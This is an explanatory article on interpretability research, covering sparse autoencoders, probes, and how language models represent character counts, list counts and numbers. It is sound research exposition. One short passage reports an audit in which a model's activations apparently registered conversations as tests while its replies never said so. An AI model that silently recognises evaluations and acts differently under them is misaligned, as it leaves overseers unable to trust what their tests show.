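# Translating a neural network's categories into concepts people can read

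## What does it mean to translate a model's categories into words?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. During training, the network comes to treat some inputs alike and others differently, but nobody names these groupings. Interpretability researchers try to find them and put them into words. This is a kind of translation from lists of numbers into a concept vocabulary, the set of human-readable labels available to the translator. A translation is faithful if it matches what the network represents and uses. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from translations that read well but aren't faithful.

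Counting is a convenient test case because the right answer is known. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, places line breaks in text of fixed width. One of their prompts has an implicit limit of 50 characters per line and stops after the word "called", 42 characters into the current line. The next word would be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct continuation is a line break. A person looking at the page would label the situation "42 characters into the line", but that doesn't establish whether anything inside the model corresponds to the label.

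### From text to activations

Before text reaches a language model, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an integer. The model receives these integers instead of letters, so the length of a line is not visible in its input the way it is to a reader.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe how a transformer, the design behind most language models, processes tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A series of layers then modifies the vector, and a final step converts it into a score for each token that could come next. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, and the MLP layers between them transform each token's vector separately.

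All these layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. In the prompt about aluminum, the activation of interest is the state of the residual stream at the word "called".

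In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect each number in that list to have its own meaning, with the seventeenth, say, holding the character count. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give a model with identical behavior but completely different numbers. Meaning therefore has to lie in directions through the space, not in its particular coordinates.

### Features as directions

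A feature is a property of the input that a model represents in its activations, such as "written in French" or "near the end of a line". The definition is looser than it looks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three ways of making it precise and advised against settling on one too early. Their working picture is that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation x is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of whichever features are present:

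x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature and a₁ is how strongly that feature is active. In a familiar example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand perpendicular directions. A model whose activations have a thousand numbers can still hold more than a thousand features if their directions overlap somewhat, an arrangement called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example small enough to check by hand. Three directions of length one lie in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, and each feature is either absent or positive. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction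 (the two lists multiplied entry by entry and added up). If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so recovery is exact. But if all three features are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

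The tradeoff in superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn superposition through training alone. They gave small networks five features to store in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were common, but stored extra ones when they were rare, using directions that weren't all perpendicular. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

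If it does carry over, it would help to explain why labeling individual neurons (the units inside an MLP layer) often works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, a mix that no short label accurately covers.

### Probes

The simplest way to look for a category is to name it in advance. Researchers then train a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression, to predict that known quantity from activations. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe for the character count and got an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

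That strong result shows that the count can be recovered from the activation, but not that the model uses the count or stores it along a single line. Gurnee and colleagues explicitly warn against inferring the latter. A high score can also come from something correlated with the target. In chess, for example, castling rights are correlated with the move number and the notation. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which probes scored 0.89 at reading castling rights from a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about chess.

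Low scores can also mislead, because a linear probe can miss information that the activation contains. Suppose two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that the activation is the first minus the second. Each is independently present with probability p. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear probe for either feature never gets above an R² of 0.5, however rare the features are. Adding a ReLU to the probe raises R² to 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 when p is 5%.

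Sometimes a linear probe fails because it tests for a human category that the network doesn't use. Researchers had trained a network on move sequences from the board game Othello, and linear probes could not recover which squares were black and which were white. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Neel Nanda reports that linear probes worked when he tested whether a square held the color of the player about to move or the opponent's color. The network plays both sides, and its activations represent the board in these terms. By changing the activations along the corresponding directions, Nanda could edit the represented board and get moves that were legal on the edited board.

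### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only detect a quantity that researchers have chosen to look for. Gurnee and colleagues say their first attempts with probes made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to choose quantities in advance. It learns a large dictionary from the activations themselves and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Each entry is called a dictionary feature or, in some papers, a latent.

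The tool has two halves. In the form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out, the encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every dictionary entry, and the decoder adds the entries back up:

f = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and e and d are learned offsets. The list f holds the strengths, none of them negative. The columns of D are the dictionary entries, each a direction in activation space, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts all of these to make a loss as small as possible over a large body of text. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version:

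loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second adds λ for every unit of strength, which pushes most of the strengths to zero.

An invented example with three entries and two dimensions shows how an activation can be translated into words. Suppose the entries are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and someone has inspected them and labelled them "line well advanced", "text about metals" and "line just begun". The first and third can share a dimension because they never occur together. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same three directions, with all offsets zero. For the activation (4, 1), the dot products are 4, 1 and −4, and the ReLU turns them into strengths of 4, 1 and 0. The decoder returns 4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (4, 1), which reconstructs the activation exactly. In words, the line is well advanced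 and the text has a little to do with metals.

Changing the second encoder offset to −1 makes the strengths 4, 0 and 0, the reconstruction (4, 0), and the squared error 1. With λ at 0.1, the full description has a loss of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the shorter one has a loss of 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so training would favor keeping the metals. With λ at 2, the full description has a loss of 10 and the shorter one 9, so training would favor dropping them. The activation is the same in both cases, so the researcher's choice of λ determines whether the description includes the metals.

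Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The entries have no names at first, so a person, or more often now another language model, reads the passages where an entry is most active and writes a label such as "legal clauses". This labeling happens after the dictionary is trained, so an error in a label is distinct from an error in the dictionary.

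### Internal and stated categories

An internal category is a distinction represented in the model's activations and used in its computation. A stated category is one the model puts into words when it answers a question or explains itself. The two can differ from each other and from the label a person would choose.

At the word "called", the person's label is "42 characters". Gurnee and colleagues looked inside the model with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. They found two active dictionary features, one for counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other for roughly 45 to 65. Neither feature means 42, but their ranges overlap, and their relative strengths narrow the position down. If someone asked the model how long the line was, it would have to reply with a number, perhaps 42 or 40. That number would be its stated category, but the model would not necessarily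 produce it using the same two features it uses to break lines.

Asking a model what it is doing cannot replace examining its internal activity. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) concludes from earlier studies that explanations written by language models are highly plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found conversations in which the activations appeared to represent the exchange as a test, though the model's replies never mentioned it. They had no ground truth to check this against, but when they rewrote the test conversations to look more realistic, the signal weakened, as one would expect if it were genuine.

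### Three tests of a translation

Suppose someone offers a translation of an activation. There are three things to check.

- **Can people read it?** Someone who has only the label should understand it and be able to predict which inputs will trigger the feature.
- **Can the activation be rebuilt from it?** The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE): 1 minus the average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is perfect.
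- **Does changing what it names change behavior as predicted?** If a direction stands for the character count, then editing it should move the line break. Gurnee and colleagues made that edit at the end of the aluminum prompt, and the model's line-breaking changed.

Only the third of these directly tests whether the model uses the category. A good result on one test does not imply a good result on the others, as the toy dictionary shows. In a corpus of just two activations, (4, 1) and (−4, −1), the mean is (0, 0). A dictionary that ignores the second dimension loses the metals but still gets an excellent FVE of 0.94. This is because its squared error on each activation is 1, while each activation's squared distance from the mean is 17.

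Korznikov and colleagues found the same gap at a larger scale. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some used far more often than others, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its categories are wrong. These percentages are not estimates for language models, because the true directions were random and lacked the correlations that real features presumably have.

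The same team then compared ordinary sparse autoencoders on real language models with restricted versions, in which either the dictionary directions or the activity patterns had to stay at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behavior. I would not conclude from this that trained dictionaries learn nothing.

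One of the constraints was loose, because a direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point, which leaves 36% of its squared length free to point anywhere. Shi and colleagues also note that random dictionaries do worse at controlling a specific behavior with a few edits. Even so, a high readability score alone is not enough to validate a dictionary.

Even a very large dictionary can leave out things that matter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Translations into free text are also incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one model to describe a language model's activations in prose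 and another to rebuild the activations from that prose alone. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals. The reconstruction objective doesn't require the prose to be readable or true, and some descriptions contained false details. When the team edited a description to change a rhyme that the original model was about to make, the edit worked about half the time.

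All three tests involve a conflict between a short vocabulary and an exact one. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with colored shapes. Three colors and three shapes need six dictionary entries, and describing a blue square takes two of them. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, describes the same square with a single entry. The sparsity penalty favors this larger dictionary, even though it has no separate entries for "blue" and "square". Larger dictionaries often do divide a broad entry into several narrow ones, which is known as feature splitting. The character count raises the same difficulty. "Around the middle of the line" is easy to remember, but it is too vague to determine whether the line has to break when "aluminum" overshoots the limit by one character. A separate label for every count from 1 to 150 would be exact enough, but that takes 150 labels for one quantity,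 and they may be more precise than the model's own broad, overlapping features.

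## How does a model keep track of a count?

Gurnee and colleagues also used a version of the aluminum prompt that describes the element with atomic number 50 instead of 13, so that the next word is "tin". A space and "tin" bring the line to 46 characters, so no line break is needed. The correct continuation therefore depends on the current count, the limit, and the length of a word the model has not yet produced, none of which appears in the prompt. The model has to infer the limit from earlier lines. One of those lines is 49 characters long, and adding the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so that line alone shows only that the limit is between 49 and 52.

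To test Claude 3.5 Haiku on more than a pair of sentences, the researchers took a varied collection of prose, removed the line breaks, and put in new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed width. They used widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. At every width, the model predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### Four descriptions of the same count

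The two overlapping dictionary features active at "called" belong to a larger group. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the strength of each of the ten million features in their dictionary at every character count, and found ten whose strength rose and fell smoothly as the line grew longer. For most counts, two of the ten are active. The later a feature is active in the line, the wider the range of counts it tends to cover. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and note that animals' sense of number also gets less precise as quantities grow.

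The second description does not use the dictionary. The researchers averaged the layer 2 residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150 to get 150 vectors. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the averages, so the character count occupies a small, six-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. The 95% does not account for how widely individual activations scatter around the averages.

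The 150 averages, joined in order, form a smooth, twisting curve inside that subspace. In the first three directions, it looks something like a corkscrew. The curve is a feature manifold, which is a curve or surface in activation space along which a quantity varies continuously. Researchers can read a count from an activation by projecting it into the subspace and finding the nearest point on the curve.

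The curve and the ten features describe the same thing. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. But describing one curve as ten separate pieces makes the account longer than it needs to be, which they call a complexity tax.

The fourth description is a set of 150 probes, one for each count from 1 to 150. Together they turn an activation into a probability for each count. The researchers found these probes useful for working out what individual parts of the model do to the count, while the six-dimensional subspace was better for editing it.

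### What a high probe score leaves out

As noted in the previous section, a single linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can do this even if the counts lie along a winding curve rather than a straight line, as long as the count rises steadily in one direction.

A probe can recover a count perfectly while missing nearly all of the variance in the model's representation. For example, suppose a model represents each count as a point on a corkscrew, (10 cos θ, 10 sin θ, h), where θ goes through several full turns between the first count and the last, and h rises steadily from −1 to 1. A probe that uses only h recovers every count exactly, with an R² of 1. But h holds only about 0.3% of the variance, because the circular part has a variance of 100 and h has a variance of about one third.

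An R² of 0.985 also leaves room for sizable errors. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, the standard deviation is about 43 characters, so the typical error would be 43 × √0.015, or about 5 characters. The 150 separate probes, trained on activations after layer 1, also had a typical error of 5. Errors of that size are too large to show whether "aluminum" overshoots by one character.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the error to noise in the representation, which would fit the broad ranges of the ten features. The figure is an average over short and long lines in an early layer. The representation sharpens over the next few layers. Errors are presumably smaller near the start of a line, where each feature covers a narrower range.

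A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighboring counts similar and distant ones distinguishable, which helps explain why training would produce one. On a straight line, the vectors for neighboring counts would have to be far enough apart to stand out from the noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers rescale their vectors between layers, which would squeeze the long ones back together. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would solve that problem but take 150 dimensions.

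The direction for one count is similar to those of its neighbors, points somewhat away from those of counts further off, and is slightly similar again to those of counts further still. This pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, results from the compromise. They reproduced it without a language model by starting with 150 vectors arranged in a circle, each similar only to its neighbors, and finding the best approximation in five dimensions. Ringing is thus a form of the interference that superposition causes, in this case among the values of a single quantity.

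### From token lengths to a line break

The computation starts with the number of characters in each token, which the token's vector already reflects before any layer has run. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, do most of the remaining computation. For each token, a head computes two vectors, a query and a key. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token so far. The larger the dot product, the more information the head copies from that token.

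In layer 0, the model's first layer, several heads produce rough estimates of the character count. For the first few tokens of a line, such a head attends almost entirely to the preceding newline, and then it spreads its attention over a window of recent tokens. Suppose a head attends to the newline for 4 tokens and then has a window of 8, and that tokens average 4 characters. While the head attends to the newline, its output favors a count of 4 × 4 = 16. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the current token must be at least 12 tokens into the line, and the output favors 12 × 4 = 48. The head also adjusts its estimate up or down when the tokens in its window are longer or shorter than average.

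No single head of this kind is accurate, and each one's output varies almost entirely along one direction. But the heads have different windows, and their outputs add up in the residual stream to form the curve. Five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding six heads from layer 1, which refine the first estimate, raises the R² to 0.97.

The model measures the width of earlier lines in much the same way, using a partly different set of heads, and represents the result at the newline tokens. The researchers did not work out how it combines the widths of several lines into one limit.

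Next, the model has to compare the count with the width, and here the curve has an advantage that has nothing to do with storage. In a simplified version, place each count c on a circle at an angle of c × α. The dot product of a count i and a width k is then

cos((k − i)α)

which is largest when the line is exactly full. If the head's weights first rotate the vector for the count forward by 5α, the dot product becomes

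cos((k − i − 5)α)

which is largest when five characters remain, whatever the width of the line. On a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. That only grows as the line fills up, and it has no peak to mark the end.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. The heads' query and key weights rotate the count curve against the width curve, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads attend increasingly to the previous newline as the end of the line approaches. One such head would not be enough to track how many characters remain, because its output is about the same with 5 left as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs traces a new curve that represents the number of characters remaining.

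In both prompts, 8 characters remain on the line. Including the space, "tin" takes 4 and "aluminum" takes 9. About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. Dictionary features at this stage respond to whether the word fits. One of them is active when the likely next word would overrun the line, and it raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum".

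The researchers tested the flat boundary on real text and got an AUC of 0.91. This is the probability that a randomly chosen place with a line break scores higher than a randomly chosen place without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the shortfall comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word. The account also doesn't fully explain words made of several tokens, and the researchers did not study how the model handles several plausible next words of different lengths.

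### Changing the count

The findings so far don't show whether the model uses the count or computes it and then ignores it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace from one early layer by setting the activations' components in it to zero. The model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. They compared this with the effect of removing a random subspace of the same size.

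A subspace can contain other information as well, so damage from removing it doesn't prove that the count was responsible. The researchers think this is less of a worry here, because the count is present at nearly every token and would interfere with anything else stored in the same place. Their second experiment, the edit to the aluminum prompt mentioned earlier, was more precise. They replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for some other count c:

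new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

They made this change in three neighboring early layers and adjusted the token before "called" to match. Editing only the six dimensions was enough to change the model's line-breaking. A similar edit to the number of characters remaining also changed the probability of a newline. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the curve, although they come from a single prompt.

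The third test checked a prediction about errors. The researchers noticed that some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead. In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks a place where it makes sense to restart the count. If the account of the mechanism is right, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disrupt the count.

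As predicted, inserting the two characters into the aluminum prompt disrupted the newline prediction, even though the researchers kept the line the same length. Predicting this strange mistake in advance supports the explanation more strongly than fitting the model's successes alone would. The researchers then tried 180 different pairs of characters. With most pairs, a newline remained the most likely next token, but a few had a large effect, mainly pairs that occur in code or as separators, such as ">>" and "||". The pairs that drew more attention away from the newline also tended to reduce its probability more. The researchers call these cases visual illusions, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

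### Does the curve appear in other models?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the study on it. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same curve in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe for the count at every layer. The table gives the layer where the probe did best and the share of variance among that layer's average activations that the first three PCA directions explain.

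| Model | Best layer | R² of linear probe | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

These models broadly resemble Haiku. Most have a smooth, ordered curve in a few dimensions, and the dictionaries for Llama and Gemma 2 contain features that each respond to a limited range of counts, though automatically written labels often omit this. The details differ from Haiku's. Three directions are usually enough, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used six, and the count is easiest to read in later layers, never in the first two. The probes are also much less accurate. With counts spread evenly up to 150, Llama's R² of 0.791 corresponds to a typical error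 of about 20 characters, although a linear probe may miss information that lies along the curve.

GPT-2 is the clearest exception. Even its largest version predicted only 19.7% of the line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the models differ because they saw different amounts of wrapped text in training. So size alone doesn't produce a count curve, and models seem to acquire one when it helps them predict their training data.

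Some caution is needed about the corkscrew shape because PCA tends to produce arcs and loops from any sequence of vectors that changes smoothly. Sinii and Balagansky measured how fast the curve turns in the first two PCA directions and found one full turn about every 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, close to the 150-character length of their lines. The length of the turn may therefore reflect the range they chose to average over rather than a fixed period inside the model. The same caution applies to *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, which describes a loop that makes exactly one turn over a chain of reasoning, although that study also supports its claim with interventions.

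Interventions are a better guide than shape to how a model keeps track of a count. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the three main count directions from layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's line breaks became much less accurate. Removing three random directions had no effect. This repeats the ablation result from Haiku in a second model.

The same team then trained Llama to bring its activations closer to an ideal corkscrew, without ever rewarding it for a correct line break. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on line breaks brought it down to 4.6. But when the researchers copied only the improved corkscrew coordinates into the original model, the error barely moved, from 13.5 to 12.9, so the cleaner curve alone seems to explain little of the improvement.

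A comparison of the two trained models supports the same conclusion. The ideal corkscrew accounted for 93% of the variance in the model trained on geometry and 73% in the one trained on line breaks, yet the second model broke lines more accurately. Llama's accuracy evidently depends on those three directions, but it is not limited by how closely the curve matches the ideal corkscrew. Todd and colleagues could recover much of the improvement by copying other directions or later layers, so the training must have changed more than the part of the model they targeted.

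In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found the rotating comparison in a task with no line breaks. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a set length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 attend to the requested length. One is most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end. Their activity overlaps, in an arrangement like that of Haiku's line-end heads.

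The model also uses these heads when the prompt doesn't state a length. Given two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will have the same length, and it represents this expected length at the mark that closes each string. When the researchers replaced the activations at those marks with ones from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted an end at about the shorter length. The expected length and the current position lie on two curves, which the heads align much as Haiku's heads align count and width. Dunefsky and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output was strong and found the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, haiku and the cells of text tables. They picked these examples by hand, so the list shows a range of uses but not how common each one is.

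These studies all look at finished models, but Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, followed a small transformer while it learned to break lines at one fixed width. Its line breaks abruptly became accurate at the same time as the curve appeared. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve took shape. This makes it harder to argue that the curve is incidental to the skill.

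### Counting items in lists and pictures

Counting the characters on a line is a special case because being off by a few is usually good enough, whereas someone who asks how many apples are in a list wants the exact number. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) studied how models count items in a list, mainly using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that also reads images.

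The researchers' main tool, CountScope, takes the activation of one item in a list, puts it in place of an item in a short separate prompt that asks for a count, and records the number the model gives. For a list that repeats the word "apple", the third apple yields "three", the fourth yields "four", and so on. The probability of the matching number was at least 0.94 for the first seven positions and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. Each item's activation therefore contains a running count, which the model can turn into a number word in a different context.

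It isn't clear from this whether the model adds up all the items at the end or updates a running total. Suppose a source list has six apples and a target list has four, and the researchers replace the first two apples of the target with the last two from the source. The target still has four items, so a model that adds them up at the end would answer 4. If the model instead keeps a running total, it would be at 6 by the second apple and finish at 8.

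The answers tended to follow the second pattern. Hasani and colleagues score such experiments by averaging the rise in the predicted answer's probability and the fall in the original answer's probability. With two transplanted items, the score was 0.90 when the question came before the list and 0.16 when it came after. The evidence for a running counter is therefore much stronger when the model is told what to count before it processes the list.

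Hasani and colleagues infer that the model bases its final answer on the largest running count anywhere in the list, rather than just copying the last item's count. When they replaced the last item with one from a longer list, the answer tended toward the longer list's total. When the replacement came from a shorter list, the answer tended toward one less than the true count. The model also seems to keep a separate counter for each kind of fruit when a list groups them. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple carries a count of 4, not 6. If only a single item interrupts the apples, the count continues.

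When a model does what a person would call counting fruit in a list, much of what it tracks internally is punctuation. In lists where every item is different, the probability of the matching number at each item falls to 0.12 by the ninth, while the commas still give a clear number with a probability of at least 0.90. From the second onward, each comma carries the position of the item that follows it, so the third comma yields "four". When the researchers gave every comma the activation of the first one, the model's performance collapsed, even though all the items were still there.

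The geometry of this count partly resembles that of the character count. The average activations for different positions lie in order, and those for larger numbers sit closer together, similar to the widening ranges in Haiku. The researchers could also change the position the model assigned to an item. When they added the difference between the average activations for positions six and three to the third apple's activation, the model treated that apple more like the sixth.

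The two counts build up differently. Haiku's heads estimate positions of up to 150 characters within two layers, with an error of around 5. In Qwen, the numbers from 1 to 9 become readable one after another between roughly layer 5 and layer 16, with larger numbers needing deeper layers. Hasani and colleagues suggest that this is why language models struggle with long lists, since a model has a limited number of layers. These results come from different models and tests, but they fit the idea that a model can reach a rough total by adding many estimates in parallel, while an exact total takes a sequence of steps.

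Counting objects in images works in broadly the same way, but with more noise. The model still keeps running counts, and the total is usually strongest near the last object in reading order. But the total is spread over neighboring regions, and at higher resolutions more of it is in the background than in the objects. Sensitivity drops beyond about five objects. *Counting Circuits* (2026) also finds that such models are precise for small numbers but only estimate larger ones, and compares this to human counting.

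Hasani and colleagues drew lines that divided each image into four regions and asked the model for the total number of objects. For images with 10 to 20 objects, the lines raised accuracy from 10.0% to 50.4%, whereas asking the model to reason step by step about the undivided image gave only 15.3%. The average probability with which CountScope found the correct count for each of the last three regions also rose, from 0.18 without the lines to 0.37 with them, as expected if the model started a new count in each region.

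## What categories does a model use for numbers, and does it report the same ones?

In the line-breaking studies, the model had to compute a count that doesn't appear in its input. A written number such as 37 does appear, but the model receives it as tokens, without its value. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, gives every integer from 0 to 999 its own token, so nothing in the input marks 37 as larger than 36. The model learns anything it represents about a number's value from how people use numbers in text.

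### Numbers as positions on several clocks

To find out what a model has learned about numbers, researchers put its token vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on in order and look for repeating patterns. A Fourier transform measures how strongly the vectors rise and fall at each period. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in word vectors produced by much older methods.

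A periodic feature works like a clock hand that goes around once every T numbers. For a number n, the hand points to

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

The table shows where the three hands point for 37.

| Period | Turns by 37 | Angle | What the angle gives | Nearest numbers at the same angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.5 | 180° | odd | 35 and 39 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 144° | remainder 2 when divided by 5 | 32 and 42 |
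| 10 | 3.7 | 252° | last digit 7 | 27 and 47 |

In exact arithmetic, the last row makes the other two unnecessary, since every number ending in 7 is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The extra clocks help when activations are noisy. For example, 37 and 38 are only 36 degrees apart on the period-10 clock but 180 degrees apart on the period-2 clock.

The three hands together can't distinguish 37 from 47 or 137, so the model needs another way to represent size. It might use longer periods. On a clock with period 100, 37 is at 133 degrees and 47 is at 169. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the whole representation as a generalized helix, a shape that circles while moving steadily forward.

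This code is very similar from one model to the next. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all eight shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. The team also built a probe out of sine waves and used it on numbers in ordinary English sentences. It usually recovered the exact value more than 90% of the time, even for numbers absent from its training data. Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. Probes trained only on artificial arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary sentences, which is a reason for caution about the many number studies that use only such prompts.

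### A peak at period 10 is not yet a category

It is tempting to see a peak at period 10 and conclude that the model sorts numbers by their last digit. Fu and colleagues proved that this doesn't follow. A simplified version of their construction gives each number below 1,000 a single value:

A × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit)

With A = 1 and B = 0.001, the number 37 has the value 7.003. Every number ending in 7 falls between 7 and 7.099, so nine cutoffs are enough to sort all the numbers by last digit. With B = 1, the value of 37 is 7 + 3 = 10, and 28, 46 and 55 also have the value 10. The groups for different last digits now overlap heavily, and the overlap increases as B grows. But the average value for each last digit is still exactly 1 higher than for the digit before. The strength of the signal at period 10 depends only on how these averages differ, so it is the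 same in both cases.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several designs of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, then fitted linear probes to predict the remainder. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 96 for period 2 and 85 for period 10. An LSTM, an older design that processes text strictly one token at a time, stayed at chance, even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

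The peaks can arise from word frequencies alone. A count of how often each number occurs in the training text already has them, presumably because people write round numbers more often. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with a random draw from those frequencies, the trained transformer kept its peaks, but the probes did no better than chance. Sorting by remainder therefore depends on which words and other numbers a number appears with. Large pretrained transformers pass this stricter probe test, so "ends in 7" is a reasonable candidate for one of their categories. For the LSTM, the same label would be easy to understand but would not accurately describe the model's categories.

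### A compressed scale for size

Psychologists have long argued that people's sense of number is roughly logarithmic, with 1 and 10 feeling about as far apart as 10 and 100. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for the same compression in language models. They took numbers close to 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, put each into a prompt of simple equations that led the model to repeat it, and recorded the activation at the final equals sign. They then used PCA to reduce the activations to a single direction.

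Their measure, β, is the factor by which the steps between successive groups grow. On an evenly spaced number line, the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times the step from 100 to 1,000, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale, all the steps are equal and β is 1. Six models had values between 0.54 and 1.33, which is close to logarithmic. In five of them, the direction also kept the numbers almost perfectly in order. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, with a rank correlation of only 0.41.

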